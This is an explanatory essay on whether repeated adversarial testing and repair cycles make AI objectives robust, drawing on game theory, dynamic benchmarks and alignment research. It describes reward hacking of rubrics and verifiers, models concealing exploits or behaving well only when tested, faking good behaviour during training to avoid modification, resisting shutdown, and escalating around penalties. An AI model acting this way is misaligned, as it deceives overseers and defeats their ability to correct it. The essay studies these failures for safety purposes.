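# Do repeated rounds of stress testing and repair make learned objectives more robust?

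## What the cycle is and what it is meant to improve

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model acts, a scoring rule assigns a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Because the score only approximates what the developers want, models sometimes find unwanted behaviour that scores well. A common response is to search for such failures deliberately, change whatever allowed them, retrain the model and search again. Some researchers hope that enough repetitions will produce a model whose goals hold up in situations nobody tested, while others doubt that any amount of searching can achieve this.

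In a hypothetical example, developers are training a language model to answer medical questions. For each question, they write a rubric that lists criteria and the points attached to each, such as points for naming the likely cause or telling the patient when to see a doctor. A grading program adds up the points, and training pushes the model towards answers with higher totals. A tester then looks for a bad answer with a high total and finds one that names the cause and says when to see a doctor but recommends a dangerous dose, for which the rubric deducts nothing. The developers add a criterion that deducts points for a wrong dose, retrain the model on the amended rubric, and hand it back to the tester.

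*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports a similar cycle, in which an adversary model does the testing and an automatic step writes the new criteria. Across its runs, the most common exploits were wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised, as in the illustration. In 247 of 293 first-round cases, the adversary beat the patched rubric with a new exploit, which a second round then patched. The same run also tested rubrics as new tasks came in. On the 2,796 tasks whose rubrics the adversary beat, repair raised the share in which the honest answer outscored the exploit from 0.1% to 33%, a large gain, although the honest answer still failed to outscore the exploit in the other two thirds.

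*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes such a loop in more detail for verifiers, the programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. The attacker is a model told to cheat, and it can read the verifier's code. When it earns the target reward, a judge model decides whether it cheated, solved the task legitimately or got the reward for no clear reason, to keep honest solutions from reaching the fixer as exploits. The loop accepts a repair only after validation, and the attacker then starts on the repaired version. The loop stops when it runs out of iterations, and it may stop earlier if the attacker fails within its own budget. Whether it stops early depends on how hard the attacker tried as well as on how good the verifier has become.

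Validation matters because repairs are often wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote new tests to block bad solutions to programming tasks, but 61.9% of those tests failed on the known correct solution. Using them in training without checking them first would have penalized correct solutions.

### Three objectives and two faults

In the medical example, "objective" can refer to three things. The training objective is the reward, loss or grading rule that training optimises, which here is the rubric. The intended objective is what the designers want, which here is sound medical advice. The learned objective is the goal the trained model pursues in practice, and an observer has to infer it from how the model acts across many situations. An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the training objective but fails the intended one.

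A trained model may give bad advice because its training objective is flawed. The original rubric ignored doses, so a model that had learned it exactly would still recommend dangerous ones. Alternatively, the objective may be good, but the model may have learned something else that scored equally well in training. The usual example is an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It learned to run right whether or not the coin was there.

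*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the two problems the names that most of the field still uses. Outer alignment means getting the training objective to match what the designers want, and inner alignment means getting the goal inside the model to match the training objective. The paper discusses "mesa-optimizers", learned models that themselves search for actions serving some goal, and points out that practitioners choose the training objective directly but cannot directly specify the goal that the model develops.

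These faults call for different repairs. Rewriting the reward does not fix the CoinRun agent while the coin stays at the right, because running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward on every training level. *Discussion: Objective Robustness and Inner Alignment Terminology* (2021), a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, makes the general point that the score an objective would give to behaviour outside training has no effect on the model that training produces. A developer can often find the cause by scoring the failed behaviour with the existing reward. The dangerous dose gets full marks, which points to a fault in the reward, while running past the coin gets nothing, which points to a fault in what the agent learned. This check does not work where the reward has no clear value for the new situation, and a model can have both faults at once.

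### Pursuing the wrong goal and being incompetent

A model may also fail in a new situation because it is confused. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, distinguished this from the case in which a system competently pursues a goal that differs from its training objective. He proposed describing robustness along two axes, "capabilities" and "alignment". Competent pursuit of the wrong goal seemed to him the more dangerous failure, since a capable enough agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better. For some systems, he argued, total confusion in a new situation would be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The cycle's rounds of training on harder situations can make a model more capable everywhere, and if its goal is still wrong, the extra capability does harm. Mikulik conceded that he had no obvious way to measure either axis.

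Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey presented the distinction at a machine-learning workshop in 2021, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define an objective robustness failure as a case where an agent keeps its capabilities in situations unlike its training but pursues the wrong objective.

By then, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) had already defined the term more formally. The definition uses an agent's behavioural objective, which is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from its behaviour. An agent is objective robust if the best possible policy for its behavioural objective is aligned with the objective it was trained on. It is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective even outside the training distribution (the range of situations that training covered). Outer alignment and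 objective robustness together produce an agent that tries to do the right thing, and capability robustness makes it succeed.

The word "perfect" is the problem. *Discussion: Objective Robustness and Inner Alignment Terminology* objects that an inference that treats every action as optimal only re-encodes what the agent does, so no agent could be incompetent at its own goal. If the inference allows for mistakes, someone must decide which actions are mistakes and which express a strange preference. Observing the agent for a limited time does not settle this either, because many goals fit any finite record. The post concludes that failures lie on a spectrum from incompetence to competent pursuit of the wrong goal, with no sharp line between them. This seems right, and it means that a learned objective is a summary of behaviour whose usefulness depends on how well it predicts what the agent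 will do in the next situation.

The dispute over definitions reflected a disagreement about what to aim for. Hubinger's approach aims for a model whose goal matches the training objective everywhere. The rival approach, which the same post credits to the researcher Rohin Shah, aims for good behaviour in training and then for a model that never behaves catastrophically on any input. In July 2021, Demski's *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* suggested that objective robustness belonged more naturally with Shah's approach. A commenter on his next post, *Refactoring Alignment (attempt #2)*, objected that only the loss on training situations can shape a model, so it was unclear how anyone would ensure that its goal matched the objective in other situations. Demski granted that, for Shah's approach, "objective robustness" had to mean something like "generalizes acceptably".

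The choice of reading matters for repeated repair. If the goal must match everywhere, one counterexample refutes the claim and no finite number of rounds can confirm it. If acceptable generalisation is enough, some errors can remain. The research nonprofit FAR.AI set a similarly tolerant standard for resistance to attack in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It would consider the problem solved once nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could permanently trick the system into giving them 10% more in a trade. The commenter on Demski's post argued that repetition itself helps, because a system that developers retrain regularly only has to behave well until the next retraining, which limits how far its situation can drift from what it trained on. This helps only if a failure between retrainings is recoverable.

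Another drawback of Hubinger's standard is that it compares a model with its training objective, which repairs often rewrite, so models from different rounds would be judged against different objectives. A model that had faithfully learned the rubric with no rule on doses would also pass. For judging repairs, objective robustness is better defined as the degree to which a model keeps pursuing the intended objective in situations unlike its training.

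### Where a repair can go

The most obvious place to make repairs is the reward, or the reward model, a learned program that predicts how people would score an answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that corrects a flawed reward using preferences between pairs of behaviours, derives a new policy from it and repeats. Under the paper's assumptions, once a further repair no longer changes the policy, that policy performs at least as well as a reference policy chosen beforehand. The reference policy may be mediocre, however, so this does not guarantee good performance. Reward repairs can also fail. In the simulated rule-making of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), many patches addressed the visible wording of a reward, and later outputs kept the old exploit while appearing to comply.

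Developers can instead add training examples, typically the inputs on which the model failed, paired with the right responses. This changes the model's behaviour on those inputs and possibly on similar ones, but it leaves a faulty reward in place for everything else.

Changing the environments alters which situations the model meets and what it can reach in them. For example, moving the coin around in CoinRun makes running right and seeking the coin earn different rewards, which lets training favour one over the other. Other environment repairs close off a whole class of exploits. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, grading is separate from the agent's workspace, so an attacker can cheat only through the outputs passed from the workspace to the verifier or through the way the verifier checks them.

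Finally, developers can penalise bad behaviour that they have learned to detect. *IR³* (2026) estimates a clean part and a hacking part of the reward that a model appears to follow, and it proposes four ways to use the split:

- train on the clean part alone, which removes the incentive to hack;
- subtract the hacking part, so that an exploit costs reward even when it looks good on the clean part;
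- hold the expected hacking reward below a ceiling, with a penalty that tightens when the model exceeds it and relaxes when it does not;
- pick out the model's existing clean responses and reinforce those.

All of them rely on the split being correct, because an exploit misclassified as clean keeps earning reward. The model can also avoid a penalty on detected behaviour either by stopping the behaviour or by making it harder to detect.

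### Four ways the cycle can turn out

With enough repetition, the cycle may converge, meaning that new attackers, whose attacks were not used in any repair, find fewer and fewer failures or need more and more effort to find them, until few remain. Robustness may instead improve but level off short of the goal. Repairs may also bring back weaknesses that earlier repairs had removed. Or failures may stop appearing in the tests while the tendency that caused them remains.

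Suppose the developers of the medical model keep a file of bad answers that the tester has drawn out, and the number they can reproduce falls from forty to two. Convergence would produce this drop, but so would a plateau, because the repairs targeted those forty cases and the file contains no others. Concealment would also produce it if the model had learned to behave well whenever a question resembled a test. Cycling is a little easier to detect, because rerunning the complete file every round would catch an old failure that came back unchanged. Rerunning the file would not catch a failure that came back in a different form, and developers who rerun only the latest attacks would miss both.

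*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) measured how far the two counts can diverge. Its system, BenchJack, attacks benchmarks for AI agents by looking for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. After one round of patching, the original exploits almost never worked, but when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks afresh, only four of the patches had cut its success rate by more than half. Three further rounds on four benchmarks lowered the success rate of fresh attacks each time. The paper attributes the good results to more careful benchmark design. In other benchmarks, the flaw was in what the grader trusted, and patching the code could not fix it. The study repaired graders but did not retrain any model, so it does not show what a model would learn from the improved versions.

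Keeping some tests out of training offers less protection than it appears to. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that developers who use a test to decide whether to abort a run or change its settings are still selecting for models that pass it, much as researchers overfit to a benchmark's test set.

### Why researchers proposed it for alignment

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attacker has found to make it fail, and its use for alignment grew out of concern about rare, severe failures. Hubinger (2019) developed Paul Christiano's framework for this in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. An adversary searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for that behaviour. The standard for acceptable behaviour is low, since honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest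 both meet it. Shah defends this narrow target in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, arguing that humans are not robust to arbitrary mistakes either, so the aim should be an agent that is always trying to do what people want.

Hubinger argues that writing acceptability into the reward secures good behaviour only on average, and only while deployment resembles training. A model that plans internally might also pursue a goal other than the one in its reward, or might behave well during training to avoid modification. Even the average-case assurance is weaker than it sounds. Suppose steps are independent and each has the same unknown chance of being acceptable, with every value of that chance equally likely beforehand. After *m* acceptable steps in training, the probability of at least one unacceptable step among *n* in deployment is *n*/(*m* + *n* + 1). After a million acceptable steps in training,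 there is therefore about a 50% chance of at least one unacceptable step in a million steps of deployment.

The "relaxed" part covers situations that nobody can stage, such as future events whose details are still unknown. The adversary only has to describe such a situation, and the penalty combines how likely it is to arise in deployment with how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. An amplified version of the model, with humans involved at least at the start, estimates both likelihoods. The scheme therefore depends on a model being able to oversee itself, which Hubinger treats as one of the main unsolved problems.

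The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is more doubtful about methods that search for bad inputs, because there are so many possible inputs that a search thorough enough to detect all catastrophic behaviour might be impractical. Hubinger's relaxation is attractive because a single description can cover many inputs, but the adversary still has to come up with the right description.

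## What theory says about when the cycle ends

The simplest reason to expect the cycle to end is that each repair leaves fewer ways for the model to be wrong. Suppose the intended objective is one of 1,000 candidates, and the model always pursues a candidate that fits every right response recorded so far. A tester finds a situation in which the model does the wrong thing and records the right response. This repair rules out the candidate the model was pursuing and any others that would have made the same mistake. The intended objective always gives the right response, so it is never ruled out. Each repair therefore removes at least one of the 999 wrong candidates, and after at most 999 repairs only the intended objective remains.

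The length of the cycle depends far more on how many candidate objectives each failure rules out than on how many there were at the start. If each failure rules out only one, the cycle can take almost as many repairs as there are candidates. But if the model follows the majority of the remaining candidates in every situation, a mistake means that at least half of them were wrong, so each repair removes at least half. About 10 repairs are then enough for 1,000 candidates, and about 20 for a million.

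*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, 2017) studies a version of this problem for rewards. An agent acts for a human in a series of tasks. Whenever its plan is worse than what the human would have done, the human shows it the best plan. The paper proves an upper limit on how many times this can happen, without assuming anything about the tasks, and a corresponding lower limit.

The list of possible mistakes can even be infinite if a small amount of error is tolerable. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove this for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. They assume that each new classifier gets all its training data right and that testers then add every mistake it makes to that data, so no mistake recurs. Each classifier that errs on more than 1% of inputs therefore adds more than 1% of all inputs to the data, which can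 happen at most 100 times. These classifiers could occur in any round, so the latest one could be among them. But a classifier picked at random from 2,000 rounds has at least a 95% chance of having an error of at most 1%.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The right objective may not be on the list of candidates. For example, a medical rubric that scores each statement in an answer separately cannot express that two drugs are safe alone and dangerous together. Repairs may then continue until every candidate has failed, in which case the developers will at least know that they need a different kind of rubric. Repairs may also stop earlier, at a wrong candidate whose failures nobody has found. Training must also be able to give the model the objectives on the list, and writing down the right reward does not guarantee this. In CoinRun, the reward already favoured the coin, but the agent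 learned to run to the right instead.

If the tester misses failures, the cycle gets shorter, because it stops when testing finds nothing. Suppose one input in 10,000 triggers a failure and the tester tries 10,000 inputs at random. The chance of missing the failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. An attacker who searches intelligently will do better. The limit of 999 repairs holds even if the tester misses failures, but the surviving candidate may then be wrong. A false alarm, in which the tester marks a correct response as a failure, removes the intended objective from the list of candidates.

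Forgetting can make the cycle endless. Suppose candidate A fails only test 1, candidate B fails only test 2, and candidate C passes both. Developers who keep only the latest failure may move the model from A to B and back forever without trying C. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) analyses a similar loop in automatic programming, where a learner proposes a program, a checker returns an input on which the program fails, and the learner tries again. Variants of the loop can differ in which programs they can produce, especially when the learner can store only a limited number of past examples. Developers of AI models can easily store every failure, but later training can still make a language model lose what it learned from old ones.

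Finally, two candidates may differ only on inputs that no tester can produce. "Give sound medical advice" and "give sound medical advice until 2035" agree on every question that anyone can ask today. A tester can pretend that the year is 2036, but a model with the second objective will still pass if it can recognise the pretence. Amin's limit on surprises holds for any series of tasks, but the paper's efficient method for identifying the reward needs an agent that can choose the tasks in which it watches the human. If two rewards agree on every task, the surprises stop but the agent still doesn't know which reward is right. This is harmless only if the rewards also agree throughout deployment, and the two medical objectives will differ once 2035 arrives.

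### The cycle as a game

The elimination argument treats a tester as a source of examples. An attacker who adapts to each repair is more like an opponent. Let *L*(*m*, *a*) be the harm that attack *a* does when someone uses it on model *m*. The developers would like to solve

min over *m* of max over *a* of *L*(*m*, *a*),

which means finding the model whose worst attack does the least harm. This is a minimax problem. A repair cycle approaches it indirectly, by improving the attack against the current model and then the model against the current attack, and such a procedure can go in circles even when a solution exists.

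The standard example is *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*. One player chooses *x* to make the product small and the other chooses *y* to make it large. At *x* = *y* = 0, neither can gain by moving alone, so this is the solution. Now suppose that both players repeatedly take a small step of size η in whichever direction helps them most:

*x*′ = *x* − η*y*, and *y*′ = *y* + η*x*.

Squaring and adding these gives the new squared distance from the solution. The cross terms −2η*xy* and +2η*xy* cancel, which leaves

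*x*′² + *y*′² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²).

The players therefore move away from the solution at every step. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step. The players circle the solution once in about 63 steps and end up about 37% farther from it than they started. A smaller step size slows the drift but never reverses it.

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses this example to compare remedies. If the players take turns, so that *y* responds to the new *x*, they stop spiralling outwards but circle the solution without ever reaching it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that taking turns also prevents the outward spiral in a wider family of such games, provided that the steps are not too large. Stress testing and repair usually take turns, so endless circling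 describes how they can fail better than an outward spiral does.

Averaging helps when the players take turns, because the average of all their positions approaches the solution. Another remedy is to look ahead. Each player works out where the next step would lead, finds the best direction from there, and takes that direction from the current position. In the example, each such step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴, a reduction of about 1% when η = 0.1. A repair cycle could do something similar by training against the attack that a repair is likely to provoke, as well as the one that prompted it.

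The example is also unusually prone to cycling, because the best direction for each player depends only on what the other is doing. Adding a penalty for extreme choices changes the function to *xy* + *cx*²/2 − *cy*²/2. Each simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η*c*)² + η². With η = *c* = 0.1 this is 0.9901, so even the naive procedure converges. Large neural networks do not follow these formulas. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) note in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization* that when the loss curves too sharply, the search for the worst attack can itself oscillate or diverge. They propose making the model less sensitive only in the directions that the attack follows, and they prove that this restricts the model less than reducing its sensitivity in every direction.

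### When every repair costs an old defence

Complete repairs can cycle, just as small steps can. For example, they can cycle when a model can resist any two of three attacks but not all three.

| Latest repair | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A | blocked | succeeds | blocked |
| Against B | blocked | blocked | succeeds |
| Against C | succeeds | blocked | blocked |

After the repair against A, the attacker switches to B. The repair against B stops that attack but removes the defence against C. The repair against C then removes the defence against A, and the cycle starts again. Each repair stops the attack that prompted it, so a developer who checks only the latest attack would see every repair succeed.

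By the same elimination argument, a model that can hold all three defences at once does not cycle and needs at most three repairs, provided that retraining preserves the earlier ones. Whether a repair cycle ends can therefore depend on whether the defences conflict or the training procedure fails to keep them. More capacity or a complete record of old attacks may fix the training failure, but neither helps if the defences conflict.

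If they do conflict, the developers can improve on the cycle by choosing one of the three versions at random for each query. Each attack then succeeds one time in three, and robustness plateaus there because no other mixture has a lower worst-case success rate. An attacker who can try ten times, with a fresh random choice each time, has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Remembering past opponents

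Fictitious play is a method for finding such mixtures. In every round, each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. In the table's example, the developers would choose the version whose remaining weakness attackers have used least, and the attacker would choose the attack that works against the most common version so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game (one where a gain for one side is an equal loss for the other). In this example, they approach one third for each version and each attack.

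The guarantee applies to the averages, so it doesn't protect the newest model. An attacker who knows which version the developers have deployed can still beat that version every time. To benefit from the theorem, the developers would have to keep the old versions and deploy a random mixture of them, or train a single model that behaves like the mixture.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the remaining gap, the amount players could gain by switching to their best responses, shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* rounds. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as *t*^(−1/3), even though the players never face a tie after the first step. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono,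 2026) then constructed games with a rate of *t*^(−1/*k*) for every whole number *k* from 2 upwards. At that rate, cutting the gap tenfold takes about 10^*k* times as many rounds, which is a hundred million times as many for the *k* = 8 game, though it has only 76 actions per player. These games are specially built, and versions of rock-paper-scissors do reach Karlin's rate under suitable rules for starting and breaking ties. Still, the slow games show that remembering every past attack does not by itself ensure progress at a useful speed.

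Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play can fail to converge even slowly. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that Lloyd Shapley found a three-action variation on rock-paper-scissors in 1964 in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. Go is zero-sum, so Robinson's theorem at least applies to that kind of game. Safety training often isn't zero-sum, because developers also care about keeping the model useful and attackers also care about the cost of an attack, so a change that hurts one side need not help the other equally.

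The double oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, keeps a growing set of strategies instead of a running average. It starts with a few models and a few attacks and computes their equilibrium, which is usually a mixture of models against a mixture of attacks. It then searches for the best new attack on the mixture of models and the best new model against the mixture of attacks, adds both to the sets, and solves the larger game. When neither search finds an improvement, the current mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. If the number of possible strategies is finite, the method must stop, because every round before the last adds a new strategy.

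Suppose the method starts with only attack A and the version repaired against A. The attacker adds B, the developers add the version repaired against B, and the attacker adds C. With these two versions, the developers do best by mixing them equally, which lets B and C each succeed half the time. Adding the version repaired against C lowers that rate to one in three, and the method stops. It has found the best available mixture, but only after including every strategy in the game.

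The method's main weakness for AI safety is that it may have to include most of the useful prompts. The number of possible prompts is so large that this offers little assurance. It also relies on someone finding the best response in each round, so a weak attacker would stop it too early. Even when it ends properly, the result can only be as good as the models that training can produce.

### Dynamic benchmarks that stall after three rounds

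In the games above, each side can find its best response exactly. Shirali and colleagues ask what happens when training is good but imperfect. They study dynamic benchmarks, in which people search for examples that the current model gets wrong, add them to the dataset and train a new model. In their idealised version, testers find every mistake the model makes on the inputs of interest, and a perfect classifier exists. Each round's training data can be an equal mixture of the original data and the mistakes of every earlier model. The learner may still get a share ε of this mixture wrong. At the end, all the models vote on each input.

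If each model's error on its training mixture, ε, were zero, a vote of the three models would be perfect, since no two would share a mistake. When ε is small but not zero, the models can share only a few mistakes. The third model trains on equal parts of the original data, the first model's mistakes and the second model's mistakes, so it can be wrong on at most 3ε of any one part. The vote is wrong only where at least two models err together. Adding up the possible overlaps gives an error of at most 11ε², assuming that the original data match the inputs of interest. If each model errs on 1% of its training mixture, the vote errs on at most 0.11% of inputs.

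More rounds do not necessarily improve on this order of magnitude. For any number of rounds from three up, and any weighting of the data and votes, the paper constructs a case in which the vote is wrong on at least ε²/8 of inputs, provided the family of classifiers is flexible enough. With equal weights, this can happen because each part makes up only about 1% of the mixture after a hundred rounds. A model with a 1% error can therefore get an entire earlier part wrong and still meet its target, even though the old failures are all still in the data.

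The worst case may not be typical, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by how one sentence bears on the other. They kept only the examples that a small network classified correctly, so an error-free solution was guaranteed to exist. Across 100 runs on the images and 50 on the sentences, the vote's error levelled off above zero. Runs that resembled the theoretical worst case early on tended to finish with higher error, with correlations of 0.46 for the images and 0.68 for the sentences. The networks had only 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable parameters, so the error at which they levelled off is weak evidence about large models. However, the correlations suggest that the mechanism in the proof also operates in ordinary training.

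Disagreement about the right answers makes the problem worse. If more than a fraction ε of the examples have random labels, no model can get them right, and testers keep reporting them as failures. These examples gradually fill much of the training data, displacing examples the model could learn from. A safety team whose graders disagree about what counts as an exploit could face the same problem.

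Two methods can get past the ε² barrier. The first runs the three-round process three times, with each run concentrating on what earlier votes got wrong, and then takes a vote among the three results. This reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of testing, and the paper constructs cases where the error stays at ε³/2 or above. The second makes the model itself more complex in every round instead of only enlarging the dataset. In theory it removes all error, but the versions the paper examines are either too slow or require too much computation.

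The theorem is also about the error rate on a fixed range of inputs. An error rate of one in 80,000 (ε²/8 for ε = 1%) would be excellent for most purposes, but much less reassuring if the remaining errors were catastrophic and an attacker could look for them.

### Retraining when the model changes its own data

In practice the inputs change because people react to the model. If a bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan, applicants have a reason to change the information the model uses. The bank then retrains on the new applications, and applicants change their behaviour again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses whether this cycle ever settles.

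Let θ stand for the model's parameters. In each round, the developers choose the new θ that minimises the average loss on the data that the previous θ produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the process converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in θ by at least some amount γ and so has a clear minimum;
- the loss is smooth, in that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data;
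- a unit of change in θ shifts the distribution of the data by at most *s*, where *s* is smaller than γ/β.

The proof compares two starting models. Their data differ by at most *s* times the distance between them. Smoothness limits how much this difference can change the slope of the loss, and strong convexity limits how far the minimum moves in response. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most *s*β/γ. If this factor is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size, and all starting points end up at the same model.

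Retraining can cycle forever if people react too abruptly to a model's predictions. In a simple example, the model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the true outcome is 0 if θ is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. If the model starts by predicting 1, every outcome is 0, so retraining moves the prediction to 0. Every outcome is then 1, so retraining moves the prediction back to 1, and the cycle repeats. Each prediction has a squared error of 1, the maximum possible, while always predicting one half would give an error of 1/4.

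Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions does not hold. With a loss that is linear instead of strongly convex, θ can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, also finds no guarantee that retraining converges once any condition fails. Neural networks break the first condition because their loss is generally not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore describes how the data react to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks better because squared error is strongly convex in the predictions.

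Keeping old data helps here too. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone, and they observe faster convergence in experiments. The example above shows why this can work. If the model trains on every outcome so far, with equal weight, its predictions run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach one half. This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' less encouraging result, because old data can stop a model's predictions from oscillating without removing the last of its errors.

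A stable model is one that further retraining would not change, but it may not be the best model. It does better than any other model on the data it produces, though another model might produce easier data. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and best models are close together when the loss is strongly convex and changes only gradually with the data, and the data change little in response to the model. "Best" still means best by the loss that the developers chose. The reward-repair method from the previous section similarly stops when a repair no longer changes the policy, and showing that this policy is good takes a separate argument.

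### The nearest unblocked strategy

So far, the set of possible failures has been fixed, even if large. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers a model that becomes more capable between repairs. In its example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, inventing a drug the penalty doesn't cover, building a separate machine to administer heroin, and finally paying humans to do it. The programmers widen the penalty each time. Eventually the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and the problem seems solved, until the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit and notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

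When the AI's best option under its current goal *U*ᵢ is *X*ᵢ, the programmers add a penalty *P*ᵢ to exclude it. The old goal still ranks every option the penalty does not cover. Since *X*ᵢ scored highly, options that achieve the same result by slightly different means probably do too. Suppose that heroin scores 100, an unlisted drug scores 99 and telling jokes scores 10. A penalty on heroin lowers the AI's best available score by only one point, and the AI switches to the unlisted drug rather than to jokes. A weak optimiser might never have found the unlisted drug, so the problem gets worse as the AI becomes more capable.

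The argument depends on some conditions that Arbital lists. The AI must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that it finds another route when one is blocked. The domain must also be too complex for anyone to list all the alternatives. A rule against playing in the centre would work in tic-tac-toe, because a person can check that no other square serves exactly the same purpose. Finally, the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Chess is too complex for anyone to list all the good moves, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because its designers can state exactly what counts as winning.

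The assumptions of the elimination argument do not hold here, so none of this contradicts it. The candidates in Yudkowsky's story are all of the form "happiness, minus the listed exceptions", and if no manageable list of exceptions captures what people want, the right objective is not among them. The set of options also grows between rounds. Suppose there are 1,000 exploits, each repair removes one, and each gain in capability adds ten. The number of exploits then rises by nine per round. If each repair instead removes half of the existing exploits, the number falls quickly at first and then levels off at about 20. It approaches zero only if new exploits stop appearing, or if repairs also block exploits that the model cannot yet find.

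Repairs can also add exploits. A comment on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an account of Eurisko, an early AI program that designed fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko kept warships in the rear as fuel tenders, ready to swap places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament's directors changed the rules to slow the swap. According to the account, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed, including one that let players benefit from having a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not slow the fleet. This is a single anecdote about a change to a game's rules, but it shows that a repair can work as intended without reducing the number of exploits.

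The post proposes a way to make each repair remove more candidates. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the list of bans grows. The robot could treat these bans as examples and infer that it should not break any vases. In the elimination argument, such a repair would remove many candidates instead of one. The post leaves open whether this approach would extend to harder cases, such as inferring a ban on imprisoning children from bans on other things, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate the human instead.

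Yudkowsky objects that a handful of examples would not convey the meaning of "poisonous" to a system that lacked the concept, because the set of molecules the word covers has an extremely complicated shape. People easily overlook this complexity because they already have the concept. The strength of this objection depends on what the model already knows. A system that has learned the concept of poison from a large body of text may need only a few examples to pick it out, whereas one that starts from chemistry would need vastly more.

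Knowing the concept is still not enough, as another comment on the post explains. Learning systems tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so this tendency helps there. But if people reward the AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule may be that reward comes from the button. Further examples of good and bad behaviour will not correct this as long as people press the button for all the good ones and none of the bad ones. This is the same problem as having two candidates that no available test can separate, but here training is also more likely to produce the wrong one.

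A commenter on Yudkowsky's article questioned whether the argument applies to anything people would build. Maximising a simple goal with ad hoc exceptions looked hopeless to him for many reasons, so he expected sensible researchers to avoid it. Yudkowsky replied that advanced agents would probably search a rich space for the best option at some point, even if their designers had not intended it. Reinforcement learning on a rubric with penalties at least outwardly resembles the approach the commenter expected researchers to avoid, although a trained model may not pursue its rubric as single-mindedly as the AI in the story.

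Yudkowsky suggests reversing the default, so that the AI could take only the kinds of action its designers have approved, instead of any action nobody has forbidden. A new drug would then be off limits from the start, because nobody had approved it. Useful new ideas would also be blocked until someone had examined them, and the reviewers could still approve something harmful by mistake.

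## How to measure robustness from round to round

Developers who test a repair only on the attacks that prompted it cannot tell how far it generalises. Suppose all the dangerous doses in the medical model's file of bad answers were for painkillers, and the retrained model gets every one of them right. It may have learned to take care over doses in general or only over painkillers, and developers would have to ask it about other drugs to find out which.

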